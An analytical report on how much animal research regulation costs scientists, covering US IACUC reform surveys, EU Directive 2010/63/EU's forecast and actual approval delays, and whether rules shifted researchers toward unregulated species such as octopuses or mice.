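In 2023 NIH surveyed IACUC office administrators about the reforms made so far. It sent the questionnaire to about 1,470 institutions, and 285 administrators (about one in five) took part. Their answers suggest that the reforms helped IACUC offices more than laboratories.

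| Changes made by | Whose workload | Very or extremely effective | Slightly or moderately effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Administrators | 52% | 38% | 9% |
| NIH | Researchers | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Department of Agriculture | Administrators | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Department of Agriculture | Researchers | 33% | 22% | 45% |

NIH's *Survey Results* (2026) presents this as an indirect benefit to investigators, because administrators could use the time they saved to help them. There is some support for that, as about two thirds of administrators said they now gave researchers at least a little more help with initial protocols, and 72% saw at least a minimal improvement in turnaround times. But administrators were judging their own service, and NIH had not yet surveyed the researchers. At WashU, protocols took 12 days longer to approve in 2026 than in 2023. One university's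 record can't show that the reforms failed, but it is a reason to measure approval times as well as collect opinions.

Scientists were still complaining after the first reforms. In February 2022 the University of Florida set up a working group in response to recurring concerns about efficiency. The group met every week until July and held about 25 focus groups, which together included more than 100 investigators, according to the university's *IACUC Process Improvement Working Group*. In 2025 the National Academies were still setting out options for simplifying animal research rules.

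Progress has been slow partly because people disagree about which requirements can safely be dropped. In 2017 COGR and three other research organisations proposed a set of reforms, including an end to the annual review. PETA (2018), the animal rights group, told NIH that the changes would have "catastrophic implications for animal welfare" and asked for compulsory training in the 3Rs for committee members. The Department of Agriculture adopted the proposal to end annual reviews anyway.

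AI software may reduce the time spent writing protocols faster than regulators do. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) discusses how scientists use AI to write protocols and how committees use it to read them. Preparing the protocol took more time than any other task in 2012, so the hours that scientists reported then may overstate how long review takes now. But committees might ask for longer protocols once they become easy to write.

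### What the committees achieve

The value of these hours depends on what review changes. In the best-known test of American committees, *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) took 150 protocols that 50 randomly chosen committees had recently reviewed and had a different committee review each one again. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

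This means that the verdict on a protocol depended heavily on which committee reviewed it. Review may still have been useful, since one committee might notice that a mouse needs stronger painkillers while another notices that the study needs fewer mice, and either change would improve the protocol. Testing this would require comparing the experiments that scientists first proposed with the ones they carried out. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (2013) found very few empirical studies of these committees worldwide, most of them narrow in subject and geography.

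Critics disagree about what is wrong with the committees. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (2012), whose authors include PETA staff, used public records requests to obtain membership lists from leading NIH-funded institutions. It found that animal researchers dominated the committees, and it presents this as a bias towards approval. COGR worries instead that members usually lack the expertise to judge a study's scientific design, and thinks they should leave that to the funder. Both could be right, since a neuroscientist may be sympathetic to animal research in general and still know little about a colleague's cancer experiment.

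There is better evidence that institutions can make scientists follow the committees' procedures. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, examined about 75 research facilities of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The share of continuing reviews that lapsed fell from 5.6% in 2011 to 2.7% in 2015. Investigators kept working during 47.2% of lapses in 2012, so a missed approval does not always stop research. The drop to 7.4% by 2015 suggests that closer monitoring made investigators more likely to follow the rule, and so may have raised its cost. These figures do not show whether the animals were better off.

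The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal experiments, has publicised a critical review of IACUCs in the journal *Research Integrity and Peer Review*. It objects that federal law does not require scientists to consider alternatives to painful experiments on mice, rats and birds. That is too strong for federally funded work, where the Government Principles apply, but scientists need not document a search for alternatives for these species. The Physicians Committee wants every IACUC to require a search for non-animal methods, whatever the species. COGR considers literature searches for mice a needless burden because scientists already follow their own field. Its survey didn't ask how often a search had led anyone to change an experiment, which one would need to know to settle the argument.

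## What did Directive 2010/63/EU cost research in Europe?

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008) forecast that the new Directive would add about 5% to what laboratories spent on animal research, with only about a quarter of that increase coming from permits and reviews. The forecast is hard to compare with actual costs, because countries report how promptly they approve projects but not what the rules cost their laboratories. The Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) reports that authorities decided three quarters of applications within 40 working days in 2022, but the share ranged from 8% in Slovenia to 100% in Finland.

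### The forecast

The 1986 directive mentioned project authorisation but did not require it. Even so, 21 of the 25 member states already had some form of it when officials prepared the forecast, and those countries accounted for nearly 90% of animal use. The new law would therefore add to paperwork that most laboratories already did.

The forecast rests largely on a study by the research firm Prognos, which sent questionnaires to 96 stakeholders and 25 national authorities. Replies came from 66 stakeholders and 17 authorities, but many could not give figures, so Prognos built a model instead. The model assumed that about 1,330 establishments started 9,300 projects a year, each costing €300,000 over three years. Total spending on animal research came to €2.9 billion a year, and the European Commission expected the Directive to add €143.7 million.

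| Change | Expected cost (€ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Staff training | 38 |
| Housing and care | 37 |
| Project authorisation | 23 |
| Protection of mammals in the last third of gestation | 13.5 |
| More detailed statistics | 11.4 |
| Ethical evaluation | 9 |
| Retrospective assessment | 4 |
| Inspections, work on alternatives and other items | 7.8 |
| Total | 143.7 |

More than half of the total went to staff training and better housing for animals. Europe would have incurred some of the housing cost without the Directive, because it had already agreed to new cage standards under an international convention. Authorisation, ethical evaluation and retrospective assessment together cost €36 million, or about 1.2% of spending.

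The detailed costing assumed that writing an application would take 190 hours in a country that had not required one before. In every country, showing that the project met the new criteria would take another 35 hours. At the assumed €43 an hour, a project in a newly regulated country would cost about €9,700 more, or 3.2% of its budget. Elsewhere the extra cost would be about €1,500, or 0.5%. Stakeholders said authorisation already cost them 3–4% of a project, which is close to the first figure. One respondent claimed up to 20%, but the European Commission thought this too high because it would mean about a year of one person's work on authorisation alone.

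Officials also expected savings of about €90 million a year, which they did not subtract from the total. Doing so would leave a net cost of about €54 million, a little under 2% of spending. But the savings are much more speculative than the costs. They seem to combine about €22 million from letting laboratories cover a batch of similar routine tests with one permit and about €70 million from doing fewer experiments. Prognos thought ethical evaluation could cut animal use by up to 8% in the 12 countries that lacked a full system.

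The European Commission calculated the €90 million figure in another way too. It assumed that 3% of animal studies were so poor that nobody should have done them, and that better review would have caught them. Three percent of €2.9 billion is about €90 million. The Commission acknowledged that no reliable data existed on how many studies were useless. Pairs of American committees agreed on protocols no more often than they would have by chance, so it seems optimistic to assume that reviewers would catch all the bad studies.

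### How the assumptions held up

Countries' later reports provide a check on some of the numbers in the model.

| Quantity | Forecast (25 countries, including the UK) | Reported for 2018–2022 (EU and Norway, without the UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Establishments that use animals | 1,330 | 3,487–3,655 |
| Projects a year | 9,300 | 13,222–16,212 |
| Retrospective assessments a year | 1,340 | about 4,500 |

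All of these were much higher than forecast, even without Britain. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Some countries give a single university several authorisations, and some split work into many projects that others would treat as one. The number of establishments also rose 30% between 2017 and 2018, and the European Commission does not know why.

If the forecast was right about the hours per application, 15,000 projects a year would raise the combined cost of authorisation and ethical evaluation from €32 million to about €52 million, still under 2% of the €2.9 billion. If countries had split the same research into smaller projects, each application was probably shorter, which would make the overrun smaller. Retrospective assessment may have exceeded its forecast cost by a larger proportion. The forecast allowed 35 hours for the laboratory and 35 for the authority per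 assessment, and at that rate 4,500 assessments would cost over €13 million a year instead of €4 million.

The savings from batch permits were probably smaller than expected. The forecast assumed that half of establishments would use them. But seven of the 28 countries in the European Commission's second report, including France, issued none between 2018 and 2022, and batch permits made up only about 3% of authorised projects. This percentage understates their effect, because one permit can cover a lot of work. One laboratory told the Commission's 2017 review that a single authorisation had replaced about 100.

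### When the clock starts

Authorisation was forecast to cause no extra delay if countries ran it efficiently. Before the Directive, projects waited an average of 70–100 days, ranging from zero to 200. Officials originally proposed a limit of 30 days, or 60 in exceptional cases. Article 41 of the final Directive gives authorities 40 working days to evaluate a project and tell the applicant their decision. They can extend this once, by up to 15 working days, if the project is complex or multidisciplinary, and they must explain the extension before the 40 days end.

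The 40 days start when the authority receives a "complete and correct" application, so time spent on corrections does not count toward the limit. If something is missing, the authority must tell the applicant "as quickly as possible", but the Article does not set a number of days for this.

Suppose the neuroscientist with the twenty mice submits her project for approval. Four weeks later, the authority tells her that her plain-language summary does not follow the standard format. She takes three weeks to fix it, and the authority approves the project eight weeks after that. She has waited 15 weeks, but the authority has still met its deadline. If she could do nothing useful in the meantime, the wait lengthens her five-year project by 5.8%, compared with 3% for an eight-week wait.

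Some countries use a stop/start clock, which runs while the evaluators have the application and stops whenever they send it back. This is a fair measure of how hard the authority is working, but not of how long the scientist waits. One respondent to the European Commission's 2017 review called the rule a "total loop hole" and complained that nobody looked at applications for four to six months. A six-month delay plus the full eight weeks allowed for evaluation would lengthen a five-year project by about 13% if no other work overlapped with the wait.

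Countries have also counted the days differently. Slovenia told the European Commission that it had counted from the first submission, even if the application was incomplete. Another country counted calendar days, so it reached the 40-day limit in less than six weeks. Both methods make a country look slower than its neighbours, even if its scientists wait no longer.

### How often authorities miss the limit

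The table shows the percentage of decisions that took more than 40 days, from the European Commission's first and second implementation reports.

| Country | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Decisions in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 43% | 100% | 93% | 92% | 13 |
| Portugal | 60% | 53% | 53% | 66% | 87 |
| France | 66% | 90% | 54% | 58% | 2,901 |
| Italy | 74% | 81% | 58% | 49% | 843 |
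| Germany | 79% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 2,538 |
| Denmark | 12% | 9% | 5% | 9% | 257 |
| Poland | no data | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 880 |
| Finland | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 112 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2% | – | – | – | – |
| All countries | 40% | 33% | 25% | 25% | 13,702 |

The share of late decisions across Europe fell from 40% to 25% in five years, which the European Commission calls significant progress, but some of that drop may not be real. Germany reported exactly 3,000 late decisions out of 3,800 in 2017, and those round numbers look like estimates. The next year its share fell from 79% to 16%. It seems more likely that Germany changed how it counted than that its 20 or so regional authorities all became much faster within a year. Without Germany's drop, the improvement across Europe would look considerably smaller.

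France made about a fifth of all decisions in 2022 but almost half of the late ones. Its record improved between 2018 and 2021, then got slightly worse.

At the other end, Finland decided all of its applications on time from 2018 to 2022, handling 109 to 133 a year. Larger systems can be punctual too, since Poland handled around 900 a year and almost never missed the limit. The UK was also almost never late, but it made only 587 decisions in 2017, its last year in these reports, while Germany and France each authorised more than 3,700 projects. The three countries together used more than half of Europe's laboratory animals, so the British number is probably low because each licence covered more work. If so, British scientists faced fewer waits as well as shorter ones. However, British institutions also review projects themselves, and any time this takes before the formal application would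 not count towards the 40 days.

None of these percentages shows how late the late decisions were. A decision on day 41 counts the same as one on day 200, and the European Commission could not tell how many late decisions came within the extended limit of 55 working days. A wait of 55 working days, or 11 weeks, would lengthen a five-year project by at most 4.2%.

Authorities said they were late because some projects were complex or the animals' suffering was hard to judge. They also said that some applicants had written poor summaries, had not thought enough about the 3Rs or had not paid the fee. Other reasons were that the authorities had too few administrative staff, held committee meetings too rarely and were still clearing old backlogs. The Directive accepts only the complexity of the project as a reason for an extension. More staff could therefore reduce much of the delay without changing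 the protection the animals receive.

An authority that meets the limit of 40 working days takes about 56 calendar days, less than the old average of 70–100. So the Directive may have shortened waits in countries that used to be slow. But officials did not define the old average precisely, and it may include weeks of corrections, which the new limit excludes. The forecast of no extra delay could be right for Europe as a whole, but it was clearly wrong for laboratories that had needed no permission before.

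### What laboratories told the 2017 review

Laboratories that took part in the 2017 review were more positive about the Directive's overall effect than about its paperwork. Nearly 70% agreed that it allowed high-quality animal research to continue where necessary, and 5% disagreed. But only 46% were satisfied with how authorities evaluated and authorised projects. Of the 691 that answered a question about deadlines, 47% said decisions did not arrive in time. The figure was 74% in France and 32% elsewhere.

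French laboratories complained about lateness more than twice as often as the others. Their complaints were fairly accurate, since French authorities themselves reported that 66% of their decisions in 2017 had taken more than 40 days. French laboratories also sent in a third of all replies, so the average for Europe partly reflects one slow system.

The European Commission also asked 52 organisations for their views. Among research, industry and other groups outside animal protection, 87% agreed that high-quality research could continue, compared with 36% of animal protection groups. Some animal protection groups objected to the question's premise that animal research could be of high quality. Animal protection groups were more likely to agree that the Directive had created equal conditions across Europe. Among them, 36% agreed and 18% disagreed, while 24% of the other groups agreed and half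 disagreed.

Evidence on competitiveness was mostly anecdotal. A contract research organisation, which runs tests for other companies, wrote that its clients did not want to wait 40 or 55 days for a study to begin and might take their work outside the EU. The claim is plausible for tests that last only a few weeks. Others wrote that laboratories were sending work to neighbouring countries, or that increased scrutiny had led to cancellations. One organisation pointed out that it is hard to judge the quality of research that never took place.

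Some European animal facilities had closed or merged in recent years. The European Commission could not determine whether bureaucracy had contributed, but thought the main causes were the general financial situation and the growing number of facilities in Asia. This fits the survey behind the 2008 forecast, conducted before the Directive, in which stakeholders attributed outsourcing more to wages and specialist expertise than to strict welfare rules. About half of the experts officials then consulted supported the section containing this finding, and a quarter did not. Neither exercise traced a sample of studies to see why they had moved, so the Directive might have driven away some short commercial tests without anyone being able to show it.

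Although it was too early to measure the Directive's effects, the European Commission recommended clearer guidance on what a "project" is, training for applicants and evaluators, and a search for duplicated steps. It had found that in some cases up to three committees reviewed the same application.

### What scientists told ANIMPACT

The best account of how people in laboratories experience these rules comes from ANIMPACT, a research project that the EU funded from October 2013 to December 2016. It aimed to study everything that governs how scientists use animals, including professional norms as well as the law. The team analysed how countries had turned the Directive into national law and mapped their review systems. They also studied refinement in published experiments, asked scientists how they chose species, and interviewed the people most directly affected by regulation.

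The team interviewed 26 bench scientists: nine in Denmark, nine in the UK and eight in Portugal. All but two worked at universities, and 16 worked mainly with mice. They were mostly senior, with an average age of 50. The team also interviewed six representatives of pharmaceutical companies and three of research funders, all in Denmark or the UK. The team wanted to learn what each group considered a good system of regulation and how the existing one compared.

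There was wide agreement that animal research needed regulation. Scientists and companies thought some researchers would otherwise treat animals unacceptably, and they also saw regulation as protection for themselves. One Danish scientist said that approval by a committee with animal welfare representatives meant the laboratory no longer had to hide its work for fear of attack. Companies and funders valued common standards because these gave them more confidence in working with or funding laboratories abroad.

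Several scientists thought that the paperwork had improved their research. One in the UK called review "another level of bureaucracy", but said that it generally led to better projects. A Danish scientist said that writing applications mostly made protocols more efficient, because the team planned more before starting. If these scientists are right, the benefits of their applications offset some of the hours spent on them.

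Scientists in all three countries complained about long waits, inflexible rules and unnecessary forms. In Portugal they found the national authority slow, and in the UK they said government inspectors were inconsistent. A British scientist described a fish facility where one employee spent all day entering records into a database. Others found it hard to describe five years of work in advance, because the results of the first year might change what they wanted to do in the second.

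The most striking complaint came from a Danish scientist who described waiting a year for approval while competitors published. The scientist's collaborators abroad had never mentioned such a wait. If no other work was done during the wait, it would lengthen a five-year project by 20%. But a wait this long was probably unusual. Danish authorities took more than 40 days over only 12% of their decisions in 2017 and 4–9% in the years that followed. The scientist may have had an unusually difficult project, or may have counted the months of drafting and correction that the official figures leave out. The system may also have become faster after the interview, which took place before 2017.

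ANIMPACT found that its interviewees were largely unaware that the Directive had changed anything. Companies had noticed the new duty to report how severely each animal suffered. One representative saw this as additional administration, while another said it had made staff discuss severity more when planning experiments. In Portugal, some scientists felt that having both a local committee and a national authority was an extra burden.

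Scientists may have felt the Directive's effects without attributing them to it, because they deal with their national law and may not know which parts of it come from Brussels. Britain had licensed animal projects for decades, so a British scientist had less reason to notice a change than one in a country that had never required authorisation. Twenty-six interviews are enough to show what kinds of burden exist, but not how common each one is. The interviews also don't cover scientists who had given up animal work or moved abroad because of the rules, who would have had the most to say about the cost.

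### Why the same law costs more in some countries

Much of the difference comes from what each country did before the directive. In the forecast, a project needed 225 additional hours of paperwork in the four countries that did not already require authorisation, and 35 elsewhere. Housing costs also varied, because about a third of private establishments and a fifth of public ones had already adapted to the new cage standards. A laboratory that had been strict for years might spend almost nothing extra, although its total spending on animal welfare could be among the highest in Europe.

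Countries also differed widely in how many bodies they used to evaluate projects. In 2022, Finland, Italy, Portugal and Slovenia each had one, while France had 89 and Spain had 93. A single national body is probably more consistent, but the approval records do not show that it is faster. Portugal and Slovenia were among the slowest countries and Italy was late about half the time, while Romania, with 42 bodies, never missed the deadline in five years. Staffing, the quality of applications and the way each country counts days probably affect approval times more than the number of bodies does.

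Review may also be faster when the committee belongs to the scientists' own institution. ANIMPACT interviewed committee members in Italy, Sweden, Hungary and the UK. British institutional committees often invited applicants to their meetings, where they could explain anything confusing in their protocols. Regional and national committees usually sent their questions in writing, which delayed the application. But members of a local committee may be reluctant to criticise a colleague. One Italian interviewee thought that outsiders found it easier to tell a scientist that the research had little value.

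How much work a single approval covers probably affects the compliance burden most. Some countries treat one procedure on a few animals as a project, while others allow a five-year programme with several species and thousands of animals, and the Directive permits both. A laboratory that runs ten related experiments might therefore write one application in one country and ten in another, and wait for a decision on each. National totals of hours or late decisions don't show this difference, because a country that requires many small applications can process each one quickly and still take up more of its scientists' time.

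Countries also differ in how they treat changes to an approved project when those changes would not harm the animals. In Germany, the laboratory notifies the authority and can go ahead after two weeks if it hears no objection. But the European Commission found that a few countries required approval even for changes that would help the animals. One of the Danish scientists told ANIMPACT that if someone discovered a better anaesthetic four years into a project, the laboratory would have to keep using the old one because the licence named it.

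## Did the rules change which animals and methods researchers chose?

Some scientists have probably picked an animal or a method partly to avoid paperwork, but the evidence doesn't show that many did. The best test began in 2013, when the European Union started to protect octopuses, squid and their relatives. Octopus research grew about as fast in Europe as in the United States, which had no such rules. The bigger shifts in animal use, such as the growing use of mice, were mostly between species that European law treats alike, so the law can't explain most of them.

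### Lines that scientists could cross

The Animal Welfare Act does not cover laboratory-bred mice, rats and birds, so an American company that takes no federal money can test a drug on mice without the committee approval it would need for rabbits. Research on fruit flies needs no approval in the United States or Europe.

Whether the rules cover an animal can also depend on its age. A zebrafish hatches about three days after fertilisation and starts to feed at five to seven days. NIH applies the Public Health Service Policy from hatching, although researchers asked for a later start. The Directive protects fish larvae only once they can feed themselves. An experiment on a four-day-old larva therefore needs a committee's approval in a federally funded American laboratory but no authorisation in a European one.

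This gives European scientists a reason to finish before the fifth day, and they often mention in their papers that the larvae were too young to need a permit. But stopping then is also practical, because the larvae are still living off their yolk and don't need to be fed, and dozens fit on a small plastic plate. Comparing similar experiments in Europe and the United States would help separate the two explanations. If the law matters, European experiments should end just before feeding starts more often than American ones do.

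Rules like these should mostly change the choices of scientists who had little preference between the two options. Suppose that paperwork and waiting reduce what a scientist can learn from mice by 5%. She gains by switching to flies only if she can learn more than 95% as much from them as she would have learned from mice without the rules. She might for some questions about genes, but not if she wants to map a patch of visual cortex, because flies have no cortex.

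National figures can't show how many American scientists switched from animals covered by the Act, such as rabbits, to exempt ones, such as mice. The Department of Agriculture counted about 2.1 million covered animals in 1992 and about 0.8 million in 2018, while laboratories came to rely more on mice. The drop could reflect a large move towards exempt animals, but because the Act exempts mice, nobody has to report how many they use. Estimates for rats and mice together range from about ten million a year to more than a hundred million.

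Europe is a useful comparison because the Directive, like the 1986 law before it, covers mice, rats and rabbits. ANIMPACT found that between 2005 and 2011, total animal use in the EU fell, but the use of mice rose more than that of any other species. The use of rats fell. Mice and rats had the same legal protection, so something else made scientists prefer mice. *Phase-In to Phase-Out*, a paper that argues for replacing animals in European research, attributes the mouse's dominance to the fact that mice are cheap and easy to modify genetically. American laboratories would probably have turned to mice for the same reasons even if the Act had covered them.

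### What happened when Europe protected octopuses

From 1 January 2013, the Directive applied to cephalopods, a class of about 700 species that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Earlier drafts also protected crabs and lobsters, but the final version left them out, according to *Cephalopods in neuroscience* (Fiorito, Affuso and colleagues, 2014). Scientists now needed authorisation to operate on an octopus, but still not to operate on a crab.

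*European directive gets its tentacles into octopus research* (Nosengo, 2011) reported that, before the change came, researchers feared "mammal-centric" rules would suit cephalopods badly. They had practical reasons to worry, because scientists had no agreed way to recognise pain in an octopus or judge how deeply it was anaesthetised. Housing varied too. In a handful of octopus papers from 2010 that gave a tank size, the tanks held between 200 and 7,000 litres. But Fiorito and colleagues expected the Directive to stimulate neuroscience, because writing sensible guidelines would require research into what octopuses feel.

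The broadest count of published research is in *Research Trends in Octopus Biological Studies* (Di Cosmo, Pinelli and colleagues, 2021). They found 1,414 papers from 1985–2010 and 1,366 from 2011–2020, so the average rose from 54 a year to 137. The rates below are their national counts divided by the number of years in each period.

| Country | 1985–2010, per year | 2011–2020, per year | Growth |
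|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 8.8 | 50.1 | 5.7 times |
| Portugal | 3.8 | 20.3 | 5.4 times |
| Italy | 9.5 | 30.9 | 3.3 times |
| United Kingdom | 7.2 | 20.5 | 2.9 times |
| United States | 17.0 | 53.2 | 3.1 times |
| Australia | 5.5 | 25.6 | 4.6 times |
| Japan | 10.7 | 16.4 | 1.5 times |

The United States is the most useful comparison because its federal rules cover only vertebrates. Australia had already added cephalopods to its national code in 2004, and its output grew faster than America's. France and Germany are missing from the table because they dropped out of the ten most productive countries in the second period. But even if those two countries had published nothing after 2010, the combined output of the six European countries would still have roughly tripled, as US output did.

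The national counts add up to more than the number of papers, apparently because a paper with authors in several places is counted more than once. Papers also had more authors in the later period, which inflates every country's growth, so the comparison between countries is more informative than any one country's growth.

The comparison has two weaknesses that are harder to deal with. Di Cosmo and colleagues split the years at 2011 to get two groups of similar size, so the later group includes two years before the Directive applied, and more in countries that were late to apply it. Their search also covered fisheries, ecology and farming. If Spanish neuroscientists had given up on octopuses, a large enough increase in Spanish papers on raising them for food would still have made the totals rise. Genes, behaviour and brain evolution were one of the main themes of octopus research after 2010,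 so brain research certainly didn't disappear, but that finding is for the whole world.

Official statistics count only regulated experiments, so they should be a better guide to laboratory work. But they have no baseline, because most countries had no reason to count octopuses before the law protected them. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) gives 4,268 cephalopods used for the first time in 2018, 2,676 in 2022 and 7,055 in 2023. Spain used 6,056 of the 2023 animals. Italy, where researchers have studied octopuses in Naples for more than a century, reported only nine animals that year. A few large projects could cause swings like these, so the figures show no clear trend.

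Italy's nine animals might suggest that Italian scientists had moved to work that needs no authorisation. One way to do this is to kill the animal and experiment on its tissue, which the Directive doesn't count as a procedure. *Effect of Different Formulations of Magnesium Chloride Used As Anesthetic Agents* describes work of this kind on the hearts of 50 octopuses caught in the Bay of Naples. But the team did the experiments before Italy adopted the Directive in March 2014, so the new law is unlikely to have been the reason.

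The other way is to reuse old data. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* analyses data from 54 octopuses that fishermen caught for a doctoral project in 2002 and 2004, and presents the reuse as good practice under the 3Rs. Reuse may be good practice, and it also avoids an application. The two papers show how laboratories could keep publishing about octopuses while reporting very few, but neither shows that the rules changed anyone's plans.

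Britain provides an earlier example. A revision of its 1986 Act extended protection to a single species, the common octopus, but Fiorito and colleagues report that nobody ever conducted a study under it. British scientists may have avoided the species because they could use cuttlefish or another kind of octopus without a licence, or few of them may have wanted to study common octopuses anyway. The first explanation would be a clear case of redirection, but supporting it would require evidence that someone had planned a study of common octopuses and changed their plans because of the licence.

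De Sio, Hanke and colleagues (2020) write in *E Pluribus Octo* that the Directive caused some concern at first, but that scientists in the EU have not treated ethical approval as an obstacle. They give no survey to support this, and they had an interest in sounding constructive because they had helped run a network, funded from 2013 to 2017, that prepared the field for the new rules. However, the network attracted over 200 people, about half of whom had never worked with cephalopods, which is some evidence that the field wasn't shrinking. The *FELASA Working Group report* of 2023, from Europe's federation of laboratory animal science associations, also says that the number of studies and species in use has increased.

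A smaller study, *Effects of the Directive 2010/63/EU on Research on Wild-Sourced Animals* (Carrilho, von Merten and colleagues, 2024), counted papers on experiments for which European scientists caught and kept wild mice of three species. It found 64 from 2000 to August 2010, 20 from then until the end of 2012, and 58 from 2013 to 2022. That is about six a year before the Directive, nine a year during the transition, and six a year after it took effect. European law had protected these mice since 1986, so the study tests the effect of stricter rules, not of regulating the animals for the first time.

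After the change, a significantly larger share of the papers mentioned permits, but how often they described housing, care or the method of killing did not change significantly. Scientists killed the animals in 45% of the studies before the change and 43% after it. So the Directive seems to have made scientists more careful to mention their permits, without much visible effect on what they did with the mice. Some improvements in care may have gone unreported.

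### What scientists say decides the species

The ANIMPACT team also asked scientists how they chose their animals. They first interviewed 24 Italian researchers to decide which factors to ask about, then sent a questionnaire to nearly 500 scientists in ten European countries. Only 76 replied. The respondents overwhelmingly rated scientific suitability as extremely important. Ethical considerations came second and the Directive third. Public opinion and the views of friends and relatives had almost no influence.

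Most respondents knew of other animals or non-sentient models they could use, but said their current species was the best for their research question. They didn't think they were using it out of habit. They also expected little resistance from colleagues if they wanted to change, though many were heads of department, the people who would have resisted such a change.

With so few replies, ANIMPACT treats the results as indicative only. The team also found most of its contacts by searching for recent papers on mice, rats, fish, cats, dogs and primates. A scientist who had switched from mice to flies ten years earlier would not have been on the list, so the results probably understate the law's influence.

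The ranking has another limitation, which a bigger sample would not fix. A factor ranked third in importance can still decide many cases. If mice and zebrafish would answer a question equally well, a scientist might choose the one with the shorter application. It would be better to ask scientists whether they had ever dropped a suitable species because of the rules, and which one.

The effects of researchers' ethical views are also hard to separate from those of the law. When ANIMPACT asked how acceptable it would be to cause severe suffering to different animals, 30% of respondents found it unacceptable for a pig, 19% for an octopus and 14.5% for a fish, although the Directive protects all three. Scientists who object to making pigs suffer might avoid using them even without a rule. But the law has treated octopuses like fish since 2013, which may have helped to shape how scientists see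 octopuses.

### What the totals show

Official totals for the EU and Norway start in 2018, the first year with Norwegian data. They count animals being used for the first time.

| Animal | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 4,410,737 | 3,560,004 | −19.3% |
| Rats | 829,906 | 576,826 | −30.5% |
| Rabbits | 332,097 | 349,055 | +5.1% |
| Dogs | 14,802 | 8,352 | −43.6% |
| Zebrafish | 259,468 | 349,194 | +34.6% |
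| All animals | 8,822,404 | 7,974,226 | −9.6% |

The Directive applied throughout these years, so a change in the law can't explain the trends, although the same law might gradually have changed scientists' habits. The increase in zebrafish is especially hard to attribute to the Directive, because scientists need authorisation to use any zebrafish old enough to appear in the statistics, just as they do for mice. Zebrafish are also cheap to keep, and their larvae are transparent, which makes their brains easy to image.

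The totals also depend on what each country counts and which countries are included. In 2011, birds made up 48% of the animals that Czech scientists reported, because the figures included the ringing of wild birds. Norway alone used 1.3 million salmon, trout and related fish in 2023. *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*, from the European Animal Research Association (EARA), leaves Norway out and gives a fall of 8.2% from 2022 to 2023, compared with 4.9% when Norway is included. Hobson (2020), in *EU-wide animal research statistics, 2017*, gives 10.7 million animals for 2017, but that figure includes Britain, then Europe's largest user, so it can't be compared with the later ones.

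Britain has the clearest long series of procedure counts under a single law, the 1986 Act. Procedures rose to about 4.1 million a year in the mid-2010s, largely because laboratories were breeding more genetically altered mice, and have since fallen. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports 2,537,507 procedures in 2025, the fewest since the Act took effect. Nearly half were for creating or breeding genetically altered animals. The Act was in force throughout the rise and fall, so genetics and funding probably mattered more than the licensing system.

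A single kind of test can also move the national total. Manufacturers use batch potency tests to check the strength of each batch of a product such as a vaccine. The number of mice used for this in Britain fell from 52,213 in 2024 to 412 in 2025. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2024* (Hobson, 2025) gives a total of 2,637,578 procedures for 2024, and the fall in mice used for these tests was about half the size of the whole decline from that total. Companies may have adopted a replacement method, which would be a success for the 3Rs, or moved the tests abroad, which would be redirection. The statistics look the same in both cases.

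European figures give better evidence that new methods matter. The use of animals to meet legal testing requirements fell by 35% between 2018 and 2023, far more than animal use as a whole. The European Commission reports falls of 40% each in batch potency tests and tests for substances that cause fever, and 30% in tests for skin irritation and corrosion, all areas where regulators had adopted alternatives in the previous five years. The use of animals to test industrial chemicals gradually rose over the same period. All these tests came under the same Directive, so the difference must come mainly from something else, such as whether a regulator would accept another kind of evidence.

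Scientists have also refined the methods they use on animals. *Refinement in the European Union* found 48 studies from 2011 to 2021 in which European teams tried to make experiments less unpleasant, for example with better combinations of painkillers or less invasive ways to take tissue samples. It covers those years because they came after the Directive, but it didn't count similar studies from the decade before, so it can't show that the Directive led to more of them.

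ANIMPACT compared papers published before and after one field wrote its own guidelines on animal experiments, and found no obvious difference. But the field was better than a similar one without guidelines at ending experiments before the animals became severely ill. Apparently the guidelines described what careful scientists in that field were already doing.

### The new push for non-animal methods

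Governments have recently tried to change methods much more directly. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements, first for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, and later for other drugs. It said it wanted animal studies to become the exception in safety testing within three to five years. Companies test drugs on animals largely because regulators want the results, so the plan removes a reason to do the experiments without changing the welfare rules.

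NIH works through funding. In the same month, it said it would prioritize research methods based on human biology, such as cell cultures and computer models, and in July 2025 it said it would stop issuing calls for proposals limited to animal studies. Scientists who want to use mice still go through the same committee, but they may find it harder to get a grant.

The British government's strategy of November 2025 combines both approaches. It came with about £75 million for developing and validating alternatives, and it set deadlines for ending particular tests. Animal tests for skin and eye irritation are to stop by the end of 2026, and botox tests on mice by 2027. Botox tests are a type of batch potency test, so the strategy may be connected to the sudden fall in 2025, although Hobson's figures don't identify the products.

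In the EU, a citizens' petition led the European Commission to promise a roadmap for ending animal tests in chemical safety assessments. The roadmap, which the Commission planned to finish in early 2026, also concerns the evidence that regulators require.

These policies can interact with welfare rules. Norway's authority approves each project on the condition that the scientist switch to a non-animal method if a suitable one appears while the project is running. Once a regulator accepts a new test, a condition like this can make using it mandatory. But someone has to develop the test first, and a licensing system doesn't pay for that. If the number of animals used falls sharply in the next few years, the main causes will probably be the funding and the changed testing requirements.

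## What happened where animal research was banned or refused?

Bans and refusals have ended some lines of animal research and interrupted others for years, but they affected so few projects that they barely change the averages. In fiscal year 2011, only 53 of the more than 94,000 projects NIH was funding used chimpanzees, so stopping all of them would have ended less than 0.06% of NIH's projects. But a team that needed chimpanzees to test a hepatitis C vaccine would have had no other animal to use.

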